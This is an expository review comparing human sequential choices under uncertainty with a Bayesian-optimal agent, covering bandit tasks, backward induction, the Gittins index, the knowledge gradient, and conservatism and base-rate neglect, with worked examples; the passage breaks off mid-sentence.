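# Human sequential decisions under uncertainty compared with Bayesian-optimal choice

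## What is being compared: people and an ideal Bayesian agent

Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists study human sequential decisions under uncertainty, in which people make a series of choices without knowing the odds and can learn them only along the way. To assess how well people choose, researchers usually give volunteers a task whose odds the experimenter controls, work out what an ideal decision maker would do with the same information, and look for where people's choices differ. The ideal decision maker is a Bayesian-optimal agent. It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change a belief, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward.

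*A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008) describes a traveller who spends a few weeks in an unfamiliar city and eats each evening at one of several Chinese restaurants with similar menus. Each meal is either good or bad. Early in the stay it makes sense to try different places, and towards the end it makes sense to go back to a reasonably good one. A bad meal is a better reason to try elsewhere if the city is known for having mostly excellent restaurants. In the laboratory version, called the bandit task after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, people choose repeatedly among options with unknown reward rates and learn about an option only by choosing it. Steyvers and colleagues had 451 people play games of fifteen choices among four options.

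### The four parts of the ideal agent

The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. For example, if the hypothesis is that a restaurant cooks well four nights in five, the likelihood of a bad meal is one in five. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Utility measures how much each result is worth to the agent. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every belief the agent might hold and every number of choices it might have left. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility.

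Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, use the same scheme for judgments about what people see and hear, with a cost where others put a utility (the sign is reversed, nothing more). For a single choice the optimal rule fits on one line:

best action = the *a* that minimizes Σₛ P(*x* | *s*) × P(*s*) × L(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *x* is the evidence, P(*x* | *s*) is the likelihood, P(*s*) is the prior, and L(*s*, *a*) is the loss from taking action *a* when the state is *s*. For each action, the agent adds up the losses across states, weighted by the likelihood times the prior, and chooses the action with the smallest total.

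### One update by hand

The classic exercise needs two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each back before the next draw: eight red, four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag? The American psychologist Ward Edwards posed this problem in 1968 and reported that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70 or 80%. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, works out the correct one. With R for the mostly red bag, B for the mostly blue bag and D for the twelve chips, Bayes' rule is

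P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / [P(D | R) P(R) + P(D | B) P(B)]

Both priors are 0.5, so they cancel. Eight reds and four blues can be drawn in 495 orders, so the likelihood is 495 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3⁴ = 0.231 for the red bag and 495 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7⁴ = 0.008 for the blue bag. The posterior probability of the red bag is 0.231 / (0.231 + 0.008), or about 97%.

There is an easier route, and it shows more of what is going on. Divide the rule for R by the rule for B and the long denominator disappears:

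posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a hypothesis are the logarithm of the probability for it divided by the probability against it, so zero means an even chance. A red chip is 0.7/0.3 times as likely to come from the red bag as from the blue one, and it therefore adds ln(7/3) = 0.847 to the log odds for red. A blue chip takes the same amount away. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, gives the general form, log likelihood ratio = (*s* − *f*) × log(*p*/*q*), where *s* and *f* count the chips for and against the hypothesis and *p* and *q* are the shares of the two colours in the bag. For the twelve chips:

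0 + (8 − 4) × 0.847 = 3.39

That is odds of about 29.6 to 1, and 29.6/30.6 is again 97%.

Only the surplus of four reds affects the agent's confidence. Four reds in a row would justify the same confidence, and so would 104 reds and 100 blues, even though that sample is close to an even split. An agent that updates after every chip reaches the same answer as one that waits for all twelve. A surplus of one red takes it to 70%, two to 84%, three to 93% and four to 97%. The prior only changes the starting point. In one of Edwards's experiments, the bag came from a set of ten, and sometimes only three of the ten were mostly red. The log odds then start at ln(3/7) = −0.847, which cancels the effect of one red chip and leaves the agent at 93% after the same draw.

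To make a decision, the agent combines its posterior with the payoff of each action. Suppose that a correct bet on red pays $1 and a correct bet on blue pays $40. The agent still thinks red is 97% likely, but a bet on blue is worth about $1.30 on average, against $0.97 for red, so it bets on blue. People can make mistakes at this step even when their beliefs are correct. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* compares model observers that all form a posterior by Bayes' rule but use it differently. Some take the action with the highest expected value, while others spread their choices in proportion to the posterior probabilities.

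### Optimal relative to a model

Whether the bet on blue is right depends on the payoffs. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* defines a decision rule as Bayes-optimal "under a particular loss function". Optimality also depends on the prior and the likelihood, so changing any of the three may change the ideal choice, even though the volunteer sees the same screen.

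Rahnev and Denison write that perception researchers usually define optimal choice using a standard set of assumptions: sensory noise follows a bell curve, people adopt the prior and the weighting of outcomes that the experimenter had in mind, and they can carry out the computations. Any of these assumptions can fail for innocent reasons. Rahnev and Denison suggest that some apparent errors may occur because volunteers asked to report a faint signal feel that a false alarm is a kind of lie and prefer to miss a few signals. Their answers would be poor by the experimenter's weighting but quite possibly right by their own.

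How much can hang on the prior alone is clear from a game that Steyvers and colleagues describe. It has four options and ten choices, and eight of the choices are gone. Call the options A to D. The player has never tried A. B has one success and one failure, C has two successes and three failures, and D has a single failure. The agent's prior is a Beta distribution, which amounts to crediting every option in advance with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, an option's expected reward rate is (*s* + α) / (*s* + *f* + α + β). Three sample priors give three different best choices:

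| Prior (α, β) | A | B | C | D | Best choice with two left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 | A |
| Somewhat pessimistic (1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 | B |
| Very pessimistic (1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09 | C |

No prior of this kind makes D the best choice. But someone who picks A may be exploring too much, or may be following the ideal policy from a more optimistic prior than the experimenter's, and we can't tell which from a single choice. Steyvers and colleagues use the pattern of a person's choices to infer the prior under which those choices would make the most sense.

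### What makes a decision sequential

With the even prior, A and B offer the same chance of success on the next choice. If that were the last choice, the agent could choose either, but one more follows. If A succeeds, its expected rate rises to 0.67 and the agent chooses it again. If it fails, the agent switches to B, at 0.50. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.08 expected successes over the two choices. Starting with B is worth 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.05, because B already has a record and another result changes its expected rate less. A's advantage of 0.03 comes entirely from what the agent can learn by choosing it first.

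In a sequential decision, unlike a string of single ones, a choice now affects the information or the options available later. A diner learns nothing about the restaurants she passes by. A buyer who pays for another piece of evidence has less money left, an applicant who turns down a job may not get it back, and a gambler who loses everything cannot place the next bet. Someone can therefore judge well at each step and still follow a bad policy. A traveller could estimate every restaurant's quality flawlessly from the meals so far, go each night to the one that looks best, and never discover that one she has not tried is better.

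*How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) quotes a related distinction that Edwards made in 1962. In a static situation, the decision maker never gets to use what they learned from one decision in a second. In a dynamic situation, they make a series of decisions, and the environment may also change, either because of those decisions or independently of them. Compared with the diner's problem, the chip task is only partly sequential, because people revise their estimate after every draw but their answers don't affect which chip comes next. The task therefore tests how people update their beliefs without also testing how they choose what information to gather.

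### Reward earned and choices made

Researchers can score people by the reward they earn (outcome optimality) or by how closely their choices follow the ideal policy (process optimality). Steyvers and colleagues favour process optimality because anyone can follow the policy on every trial, but rewards depend partly on chance. For example, two players might make fifteen choices each, one always picking an option that gives a reward 60% of the time and the other always picking one that gives a reward 50% of the time. The first player expects 9 rewards and the second 7.5, but the second earns more by luck in over a fifth of such games. Comparing their choices with the ideal policy would immediately show which player chose better.

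Process optimality has its own problems. It requires a known ideal policy, so the researcher has to assume or infer a prior. It also treats all departures from that policy alike, even though the error of preferring B to A in the example above loses only three hundredths of a success. Under a strict standard, a single stray choice would prove that a person was not following the ideal policy, because the ideal agent never slips. Steyvers and colleagues avoid this problem with an accuracy rate, *w*. They assume that the person chooses an option the ideal policy allows with probability *w* and otherwise picks one of the rest at random, so a few slips lower *w* without ruling out the policy.

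Averaging over people can also hide individual biases. When volunteers have to distinguish two equally frequent stimuli, the group average is often near the optimum. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who had each completed four sessions of 480 trials, judging whether a striped patch tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer more than chance would explain.

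### A short history

Edwards introduced psychologists to economists' theories of choice in a 1954 review. He recalled that when his group at the University of Michigan began a three-year research contract for the US Air Force in the early 1960s, there was essentially no information about how well people process uncertain evidence without time pressure. The group's first experiment used four hypotheses and twelve kinds of observation. The bags of chips came later, as the simplest task the researchers could devise. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as conservatism. Phillips and Edwards found it again in the three experiments of *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966). In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards called Bayes' theorem "the formally optimal rule" for revising opinions and judged people's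 revisions orderly but too small. Researchers still viewed human judgment favourably on the whole. Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach, reviewing more than 160 experiments in 1967, described the human mind as an intuitive statistician.

That view did not last. In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that man "is not Bayesian at all", and they went on to explain judgments by heuristics, mental shortcuts that often serve well but sometimes produce large errors. By 1977 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein could suggest, in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, that the change would startle a psychologist who had followed nothing since the 1967 review. Lejarraga and Hertwig, who analysed 604 experiments, trace part of the reversal to a change of method. Edwards's volunteers watched chips being drawn from a bag and gave repeated estimates, sometimes hundreds, whereas Kahneman and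 Tversky's typically read a description and answered once. The experiments therefore largely stopped involving learning, which is half of any sequential decision.

Researchers in several fields continued or revived the comparison with a Bayesian agent. In 1980 the economist David Grether returned to experiments with random draws, this time with money at stake. Perception researchers had been comparing people with "ideal observers" since the 1960s, and after 2000 they published a series of results close to the Bayesian optimum, along with many that were not. Work on the bandit task developed separately. The statistician Herbert Robbins described the problem in 1952, and psychologists soon used it in experiments on conditioning. Economists later used it to look for departures from rationality, and by the mid-2000s neuroscientists were using it to study how the brain balances exploration against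 reward.

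## How the optimal policy is computed

Finding the best policy means working out the best choice in every situation that might come up in the task. This is manageable in many laboratory tasks because a short summary can replace the agent's whole history and the last choice is always easy.

### Belief states and the Bellman equation

The summary is the belief state, a probability distribution that captures everything the agent has learned about the task from past observations. In a bandit task with Beta priors, it is determined by the number of successes and failures on each option. Three successes and one failure give the same posterior in any order. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) also describe models of people doing such tasks in terms of a belief state, a function that updates it after each observation, and a policy that turns it into a decision.

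The value of a belief state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it makes the best choice every time. The Bellman equation defines this value for a belief state *b* with *n* choices left:

Vₙ(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × Vₙ₋₁(*b*′) ]

The first term, *r*(*b*, *a*), is the immediate reward the agent expects from action *a*. The sum is the reward it expects afterwards. Each possible observation *o* would lead to a new belief state *b*′, and the sum averages the values of these states, weighted by the probability of each observation. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Myopic choice uses only the first term. If the options are replaced with other actions, the same equation also gives the point at which to stop buying evidence and the lowest offer worth accepting.

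The value of a belief state depends only on the values of states with one fewer choice left, so backward induction works. With no choices left, the value is zero. With one left, the agent should take the option with the highest expected reward, and that expected reward is the state's value. The researcher calculates this value for every belief state the agent could be in at its last choice, then uses the results to solve the states with two choices left, and so on back to the first choice.

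### A worked example

Suppose one option pays a point with a known probability of 0.55, and the other pays a point at an unknown rate. The agent has a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the expected rate of the unknown option is 0.50. One success would raise it to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces problems with one known and one unknown option to a 1956 paper by Richard Bellman.

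With one choice left, the known option wins by 0.55 to 0.50.

With two choices left, an agent that takes the known option first learns nothing, so it takes the same option again, for an expected total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.100. If it starts with the unknown option, it expects 0.50 from the first choice. Half the time that choice succeeds, which raises the option's expected rate to 0.667, and the agent stays with it. Otherwise, the agent switches to the known option at 0.55. The expected total is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108, so the unknown option is now the better start.

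Trying the unknown option first lowers the expected reward of the first choice by 0.05 but raises that of the second from 0.55 to 0.608. This increase of 0.058 is the value of information, and subtracting the 0.05 loss leaves a net gain of 0.008. The information has value only because the agent can act on it. If the agent had to take the known option second regardless of the result, trying the unknown one first would lower its total expected reward by 0.05.

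With three choices left, the calculation needs the value of the last two choices after each possible start. After a success on the unknown option, the agent should choose it again, with an expected value of 0.667. A second success, with probability 0.667, would raise the option's expected success rate to 0.75, while a failure would lower it to 0.50 and the agent would switch to the known option, worth 0.55. The two choices are therefore worth 0.667 + 0.667 × 0.75 + 0.333 × 0.55 = 1.350. After a failure on the unknown option, the agent should take the known option twice, for 1.100, because trying the unknown one again would yield only 0.333 + 0.55 = 0.883 in total.

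| First of three choices | Result | Probability | Best second choice | Value of the last two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Success | 0.50 | Unknown | 1.350 |
| Unknown | Failure | 0.50 | Known | 1.100 |
| Known | Either | 1.00 | Unknown | 1.108 |

With three choices left, starting with the unknown option is worth 0.50 + 0.5 × 1.350 + 0.5 × 1.100 = 1.725, and starting with the known one is worth 0.55 + 1.108 = 1.658. The unknown option's lead is 0.067, eight times what it was with two choices left, because the agent can use a good discovery twice. The ideal agent explores early because an agent that starts with the known option should still try the unknown one next, but then has only one choice left in which to use what it learns.

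### Two unknown options

When both options are unknown, the agent has to keep four counts, the successes and failures on each. Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, give the recursion that they used for an experiment with 25 choices. Each option has a Beta prior, and μ stands for its expected reward rate, (*s* + α) / (*s* + *f* + α + β), as in the four-option game earlier. The value at choice *t* is the larger of two quantities, one for each option:

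Option 1: μ₁ × [1 + V(*t*+1, *s*₁+1, *f*₁, *s*₂, *f*₂)] + (1 − μ₁) × V(*t*+1, *s*₁, *f*₁+1, *s*₂, *f*₂)

Option 2: μ₂ × [1 + V(*t*+1, *s*₁, *f*₁, *s*₂+1, *f*₂)] + (1 − μ₂) × V(*t*+1, *s*₁, *f*₁, *s*₂, *f*₂+1)

At the last choice the value is simply the larger of μ₁ and μ₂.

The 1 in the square brackets is the point the agent earns immediately if the choice succeeds. Steyvers and colleagues omit it from their printed recursion. Their version would make every state worth zero, because it starts from zero after the last choice and never adds any reward. The omission is almost certainly a printing error, since they describe the procedure correctly in words. Zhang and Yu (2013), who analysed the same volunteers' games in *Cheap but Clever*, include the immediate reward.

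The statistician Donald Berry proved in 1972 that if an option is the best choice and it succeeds, it remains the best choice. Jacko points out that the ideal agent will often stay with an option even after a failure, if that option still looks much better than the other. When two options have the same expected rate, the agent prefers the one it has tried less, except on the last choice, when either is equally good.

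To turn the policy into a benchmark for people, Hudja and Woods simulated an ideal agent playing one million games. With two options and 25 choices, the agent chose the truly better option 80% of the time, and with three options it chose the best one 69% of the time. It rarely explored, taking the option with the lower expected rate on only 3% of choices when the two expected rates differed.

### The Gittins index

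Some tasks have no fixed last choice. In another version of Hudja and Woods's experiment, the game continued after each choice with probability 0.96 and lasted 25 choices on average. A reward *t* choices ahead counts for 0.96 to the power *t* of its face value, because the game may end first. This is mathematically the same as an endless game in which the agent discounts future rewards by 4% at each step. Backward induction starts from the last choice, so the researcher can use it here only by cutting the game off at some distant point.

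The mathematician Peter Whittle, whom Jacko quotes, recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". John Gittins and David Jones published a solution in 1974. They showed that the agent can score each option without considering the others, then choose the option with the highest score. This score is now called the Gittins index.

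The worked example gives the idea behind the score. Keep the unknown option as it is and raise the rate of the known one until the agent no longer cares which it takes first. With one choice left, that happens at 0.500, with two at 0.556 and with three at 0.591. The Gittins index is the break-even rate for the endless, discounted game. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, present this comparison of an uncertain option with an equally attractive certain one as the central idea of the whole theory. In symbols, with discount factor δ,

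index = the largest possible value of E[Σ δᵗ × rewardₜ] / E[Σ δᵗ]

Both sums run from the first choice of the option until the agent stops choosing it, and the agent may use any rule for when to stop. So the index is the best reward per choice the option can offer if the agent can drop it when the results are bad.

One simple rule is to drop an option at its first failure. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.96, this rule gives an expected discounted reward of 2.45 and an expected discounted number of choices of 3.35, a ratio of 0.73. Considering other rules can only raise the best ratio, so the index of an untried option is at least 0.73. The ideal agent would therefore choose the untried option over one known to succeed 70% of the time, even though the untried option has only a 50% chance of succeeding on the next choice.

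With the index, the researcher solves a small problem with two counts instead of a large one with four, and a third or fourth option adds no dimensions. The index values still cannot be computed exactly, because the counts can grow without limit. Hudja and Woods used approximate values accurate to within 0.00000005 and checked that no error of that size could change which option ranked first.

The theorem holds only if the options are independent, so that a result on one gives no information about another, and if an option's prospects change only when the agent chooses it. A fixed horizon breaks the second condition, because every choice leaves less time to profit from all the options, including those the agent passed over. Jacko notes that people still use the index as an approximation in fixed-length games, where the discounted version tends to explore too little. Reward rates that change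 on their own also break the second condition. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit* (Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues, 2021) used a task in which a square and a triangle swapped reward rates every 17 to 23 trials, whatever the participant did. Scully and Terenin add that the index need not give the best policy when the agent can accept an option without inspecting it first, or when the goal is something other than the highest expected total.

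### How the number of states grows

Each step of a game with four options has eight possible results, a success or a failure on any of the four, so 15 choices allow about 35 trillion histories. Counting the successes and failures on each option instead of recording their order reduces these to 319,770 belief states in which the agent still has a choice to make. Steyvers and colleagues reduced the number to 35,876 by exploiting symmetries between states. A game with two options has 20,475 such states if it lasts 25 choices and 4.4 million if it lasts 100. For long games, doubling the number of choices multiplies the number of states by about 16 with two options and by about 256 with four.

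The belief that the exact solution is impractical is partly outdated. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad technical overview, calls the optimal balance of exploring and exploiting intractable, which is fair as a general statement, but Jacko lists intractability for two options among the myths of the field. In 1964 a programmer used a Univac computer to solve a version cut off at 25 choices, and for decades afterwards researchers rarely reported going much beyond 100 or 200. On an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, Jacko's own program handled 1,440 choices when it stored the best action for every state, and 4,440 when it needed only the best first action. The longest calculations took days, but games of about 1,000 choices took minutes. Few volunteers would complete more choices than that, so researchers who study two options with fixed reward rates have little reason not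 to use the exact optimum.

The optimal policy is much harder to compute when there are more options or when the agent doesn't know the prior. If the agent is unsure whether good options are common or rare, a success on one option raises its estimates for all of them, so it has to track a joint distribution over the prior and every reward rate. Zhang and Yu fitted simpler strategies both with and without learning about the prior, but they computed the optimal policy only for a fixed prior because the calculation for an unknown prior was too demanding.

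### What researchers do instead

One popular shortcut is the knowledge gradient. The agent pretends that the next choice is its last chance to learn and that afterwards it will stick with whichever option then looks best. Each option gets the score

μ + (*n* − 1) × ν

where μ is its expected reward rate, *n* is the number of choices left, and ν is the amount by which one more result on this option would raise the expected rate of the best option, on average. In the worked example ν is 0.058 for the unknown option and zero for the known one. With three choices left the scores are 0.617 and 0.55, so the agent tries the unknown option, as it should. After the result comes in, it does the same sum again and may well explore further, despite having assumed that it would not.

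In games with four options and fifteen choices, Zhang and Yu found that the knowledge gradient matched the optimal policy's choices better than the other shortcuts they tried. Jacko describes a proof that it is exactly optimal with two options in a variant where rewards vary continuously and only the final reward counts. Zhang and Yu state the result without those conditions, which makes their claim too broad.

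Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, show that the rule can choose badly when every reward counts. (This is James Edwards, not the Ward Edwards of the chip experiments.) In a simple case of this fault, both options start with a uniform prior, and the first has failed once and the second twice, so their expected rates are 1/3 and 1/4. There is no reason to choose the second, because the first has the higher expected rate and the agent knows less about it. But another failure on the first would only bring it level with the second, so no single result from the first could put the second ahead, and the first option's ν is zero. A success on the second would raise its expected rate to 2/5 and put it ahead, so its ν is 1/60. With seven or more choices left, the knowledge gradient therefore picks the second.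 If the second then succeeds, the rule switches back to the first, whereas the optimal policy would never leave an option that had just succeeded.

Looking only one observation ahead can also put options in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin give an example with boxes that cost 1 to open. The agent already has a prize of 10 and may keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 or nothing, with equal chances. Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open just one more box, A would add 1 to its expected total and B only 0.6. But it can open both, so its expected total is 11.4 if it starts with B and 11.3 if it starts with A. The Gittins indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, correctly rank B first.

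Other shortcuts favor uncertain options. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to each option's expected reward rate that grows with the agent's uncertainty about it, then chooses the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a random reward rate from each option's posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw, so it sometimes tries an option that only might be good. These rules need little computation, but they can perform well below the optimum. Jacko measured how many successes different rules lose compared with always choosing the better of two options. Standard upper-confidence-bound rules lost five to ten times as many as the optimal policy, and a carefully tuned one still lost about twice as many.

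Simulation helps to evaluate and improve approximate rules. *Decomposition-Coordination Method for Finite Horizon Bandit Problems* (2021) evaluates its approximate policy by drawing reward rates from the prior, playing out many games and averaging the results, since exact calculation works only for short games with few options. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) describes a computer search for better versions of Thompson sampling, which improved on the original, especially in short games. In *Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits*, Zhu, Izzo and Ying (2022) replace the separate choices of a long game with a continuous process, so that the amount of computation no longer rises with the horizon. These methods are all reasonable tools for engineers, but they need more care as a standard for people, because someone who departs from an approximate benchmark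 may be doing better than the benchmark.

Experimenters can also make the task easier to solve. Ostwald and colleagues used a game with two buttons whose reward rates always add up to one. A failure on the left button is then as informative as a success on the right one, so the agent learns the same amount from either button. It has no reason to give up immediate reward for information, so myopic choice is optimal over all 30 trials. Such a game can show how people learn but not whether they explore sensibly. Horvath and colleagues kept that symmetry but hid the outcome whenever the participant chose the option on one side of the screen. On half the trials, people had to choose between the shape that was more likely to give a reward and the side that would show them the result.

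### What the experimenter has to assume

An experimenter who wants to call a choice suboptimal has to fix the prior, the horizon, the utility of the rewards and whether the reward rates stay the same. With two choices left in the worked example, the ideal agent tries the unknown option first, by 1.108 to 1.100. Changing any one of the four assumptions can reverse that:

| Assumption | In the worked example | The known option is the better start if |
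|---|---|---|
| Prior | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | the agent expects rates nearer one half, as under Beta(2, 2): 1.100 against 1.075 |
| Horizon | Two choices for certain | the chance that the game ends after the first choice is above 1 in 7 |
| Utility | Every success is worth the same | a second success is worth less than 73% of the first |
| Stationarity | The unknown rate never changes | the chance of a fresh random rate before the second choice is above 1 in 10 |

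The Beta(2, 2) prior has the same mean as the uniform one, so a volunteer could agree with the experimenter about the average reward rate and still have a different optimal choice. The reward rates in the games that Zhang and Yu analysed came from Beta(2, 2). The volunteers knew that all the games drew their rates from the same distribution, but nobody told them its shape.

Hudja and Woods argue that this sort of gap spoils the comparison, and they criticise several earlier experiments for it. In one from 1973, participants did not know how the reward rates were set. In another, from 2007, the instructions falsely said that each option had already succeeded in two out of three trials. In Hudja and Woods's own experiment, participants drew tickets from boxes of 1,000. They knew that every number of winning tickets from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely and that the number would not change during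 a game. They also knew either how many draws they had or how likely the game was to continue.

Utility is harder to control. Hudja and Woods paid 50 cents for each success, but people may not value the tenth success as much as the first, and they may care about more than money. Ostwald and colleagues note that, with enough freedom in choosing the costs, one can make any policy optimal. The experimenter therefore has to specify the utility before looking at the choices, because otherwise no choice could count as a mistake.

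## How people revise beliefs: conservatism and base-rate neglect

Every policy in the previous section assumes an agent that updates its beliefs correctly after each observation. Researchers can test that assumption separately by asking people only to report a probability. Two results from such tests have dominated the subject for half a century. One is conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs too little in response to evidence. The other is base-rate neglect, in which people follow the new evidence and give too little weight to what they knew before it arrived.

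### Two findings that seem to conflict

Conservatism is the older finding. In Edwards's chip problem, most people answer 70 or 80%, while Bayes' rule gives 97%. Practice helps only a little. In one of their 1966 experiments, Phillips and Edwards took people through four sequences of 20 draws and told them after each sequence which bag was the right one. Benjamin reports in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* that the answers were closer to Bayes' rule by the fourth sequence but still not extreme enough.

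Tversky, whom Edwards had mentored, lectured on conservatism in Kahneman's graduate course at the Hebrew University in 1968–69. Kahneman later recalled being deeply sceptical, partly because people so often jump to conclusions from very little evidence. In 1973 the two published an experiment that measured this tendency. Participants read about Jack, a 45-year-old who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half were told that the description had been drawn at random from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times higher in the first case than in the second, however a reader interprets the description. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, the answers were 55%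 with 70 engineers and 50% with 30, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. Participants gave far too little weight to the share of engineers in the set, which is the prior, or base rate, and this error is called base-rate neglect.

Nobody can say what the right answer about Jack is, because nobody knows how strongly a love of puzzles points to engineering. The cab problem, also by Kahneman and Tversky, supplies all the numbers. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says that it was Green. In tests under similar conditions, the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green is then

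0.80 × 0.15 / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.41

so the cab was still more likely Blue. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, about 10% came close to 41%. The most common answer, from 36% of them, was 80%, which is simply the accuracy of the witness.

Bar-Hillel thought people ignore a base rate when it seems to have little to do with the case in front of them. In one of her variants, the witness never saw the cab but remembers hearing an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The arithmetic is the same, but both facts now concern cabs in general, and the neglect largely disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman also found much less neglect when the 85% described cabs involved in accidents instead of cabs on the road. People can evidently use a base rate. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, they repeated it accurately when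 they had no description to go on.

### One equation for both

David Grether's 1980 experiments led to a simple way of putting both errors on one scale. On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the prior. Grether's version gives each of them a weight:

posterior log odds = *a* × prior log odds + *b* × evidence log odds

The ideal agent has *a* = *b* = 1. A person with *b* below 1 treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and a person with *a* below 1 starts each update as if the prior were closer to 50% than it is.

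The classic experiments measured different weights. In the chip problem both bags are equally likely at the start, so the prior log odds are zero and the weight on the prior, *a*, has no effect. An answer of 70% or 80% implies a weight on the evidence, *b*, of about 0.25 or 0.41. In the cab problem the prior log odds for Green are −1.73 and the evidence adds 1.39, so someone who answers 80% ignores the prior (*a* = 0) and gives the evidence its full weight (*b* = 1). The answers about engineers and lawyers imply an *a* of roughly 0.12. One person can underweight both the prior and the evidence, and the size of each weight matters as well as the balance between them. Someone with *a* = *b* = 0.5 weighs the two in the right proportion but is still much too unsure, answering 84% when the ideal agent would answer 97%.

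A single too-small revision can't reveal which weight is wrong. As Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out, a person who moves too little from the prior may be giving the prior too much weight or the evidence too little. Researchers therefore have to vary the prior and the evidence separately. Benjamin's review pools the experiments that allow this, with the following averages:

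| Experiments | Weight on evidence (*b*) | Weight on prior (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, one answer | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| An answer after every draw | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Ideal agent | 1 | 1 |

All six estimates are below 1. Payment is associated with better use of the evidence but not of the prior. The studies averaged in the last row of experiments vary widely, from 0.25 to 1.23 for *b* and from 0.51 to 1.88 for *a*.

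These weights vary from task to task. If people applied the one-sample weights to the cab problem, they would answer 32%, or 45% with the weights from paid experiments. Both are much closer to the Bayesian answer of 41% than the common answer of 80% is. People neglect the prior only mildly in the chip task, but something about the cab story makes many people ignore it altogether and give the witness's accuracy as their answer.

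Even within the chip task, *b* falls as the sample grows. After a single chip it averages 0.70, or 0.86 in paid experiments. Kahneman and Tversky showed why in 1972, using one deck with two thirds of its cards marked and another with one third marked. They described a sample of 4 marked and 2 unmarked cards, one of 8 and 4, or one of 40 and 20. The probabilities that the sample came from the deck with more marked cards are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People were judging by the proportion of marked cards, which is two thirds in all three samples, although only the surplus of marked over unmarked cards should affect confidence. Later experiments found that sample size has some influence, but less than half as much as the proportion.

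Explanations of conservatism differ on where the error occurs. In 1968 Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how often each possible sample would turn up. For samples of five and especially eight draws, the students spread their estimates too evenly, overestimating how often unlikely samples would occur. Their revisions agreed well with Bayes' rule applied to these mistaken likelihoods, so the updating itself may have been sound. Mistaken likelihoods can hardly explain why people also revise too little after seeing a single chip, since the experimenter has told them how likely each colour is. They may instead know the correct likelihoods but adjust the prior too little, or avoid answers near 0 and 100%. Benjamin finds some evidence for each explanation and calls for experiments to distinguish between them.

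### The same weights, draw after draw

In a sequential task, the posterior after one observation becomes the prior for the next. An ideal agent reaches the same answer whether it updates step by step or judges the whole sample at once. But a person with *a* below 1 who updates step by step discounts all the earlier evidence each time a new observation arrives. The few direct tests favour step-by-step updating over judging the whole sample afresh. In one, people who saw ten signals one at a time reached a different conclusion from people who saw the same ten in pairs or in fives.

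A weight of 0.88 looks almost harmless, but it applies again at every draw. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, simulated a person with *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.51 who draws beads from one of two boxes. In one box 60% of the beads are blue, and in the other 40% are. A blue bead is worth ln(60/40) = 0.405 to the ideal agent and 0.51 × 0.405 = 0.207 to this person. After *n* blue beads in a row, the person's log odds are

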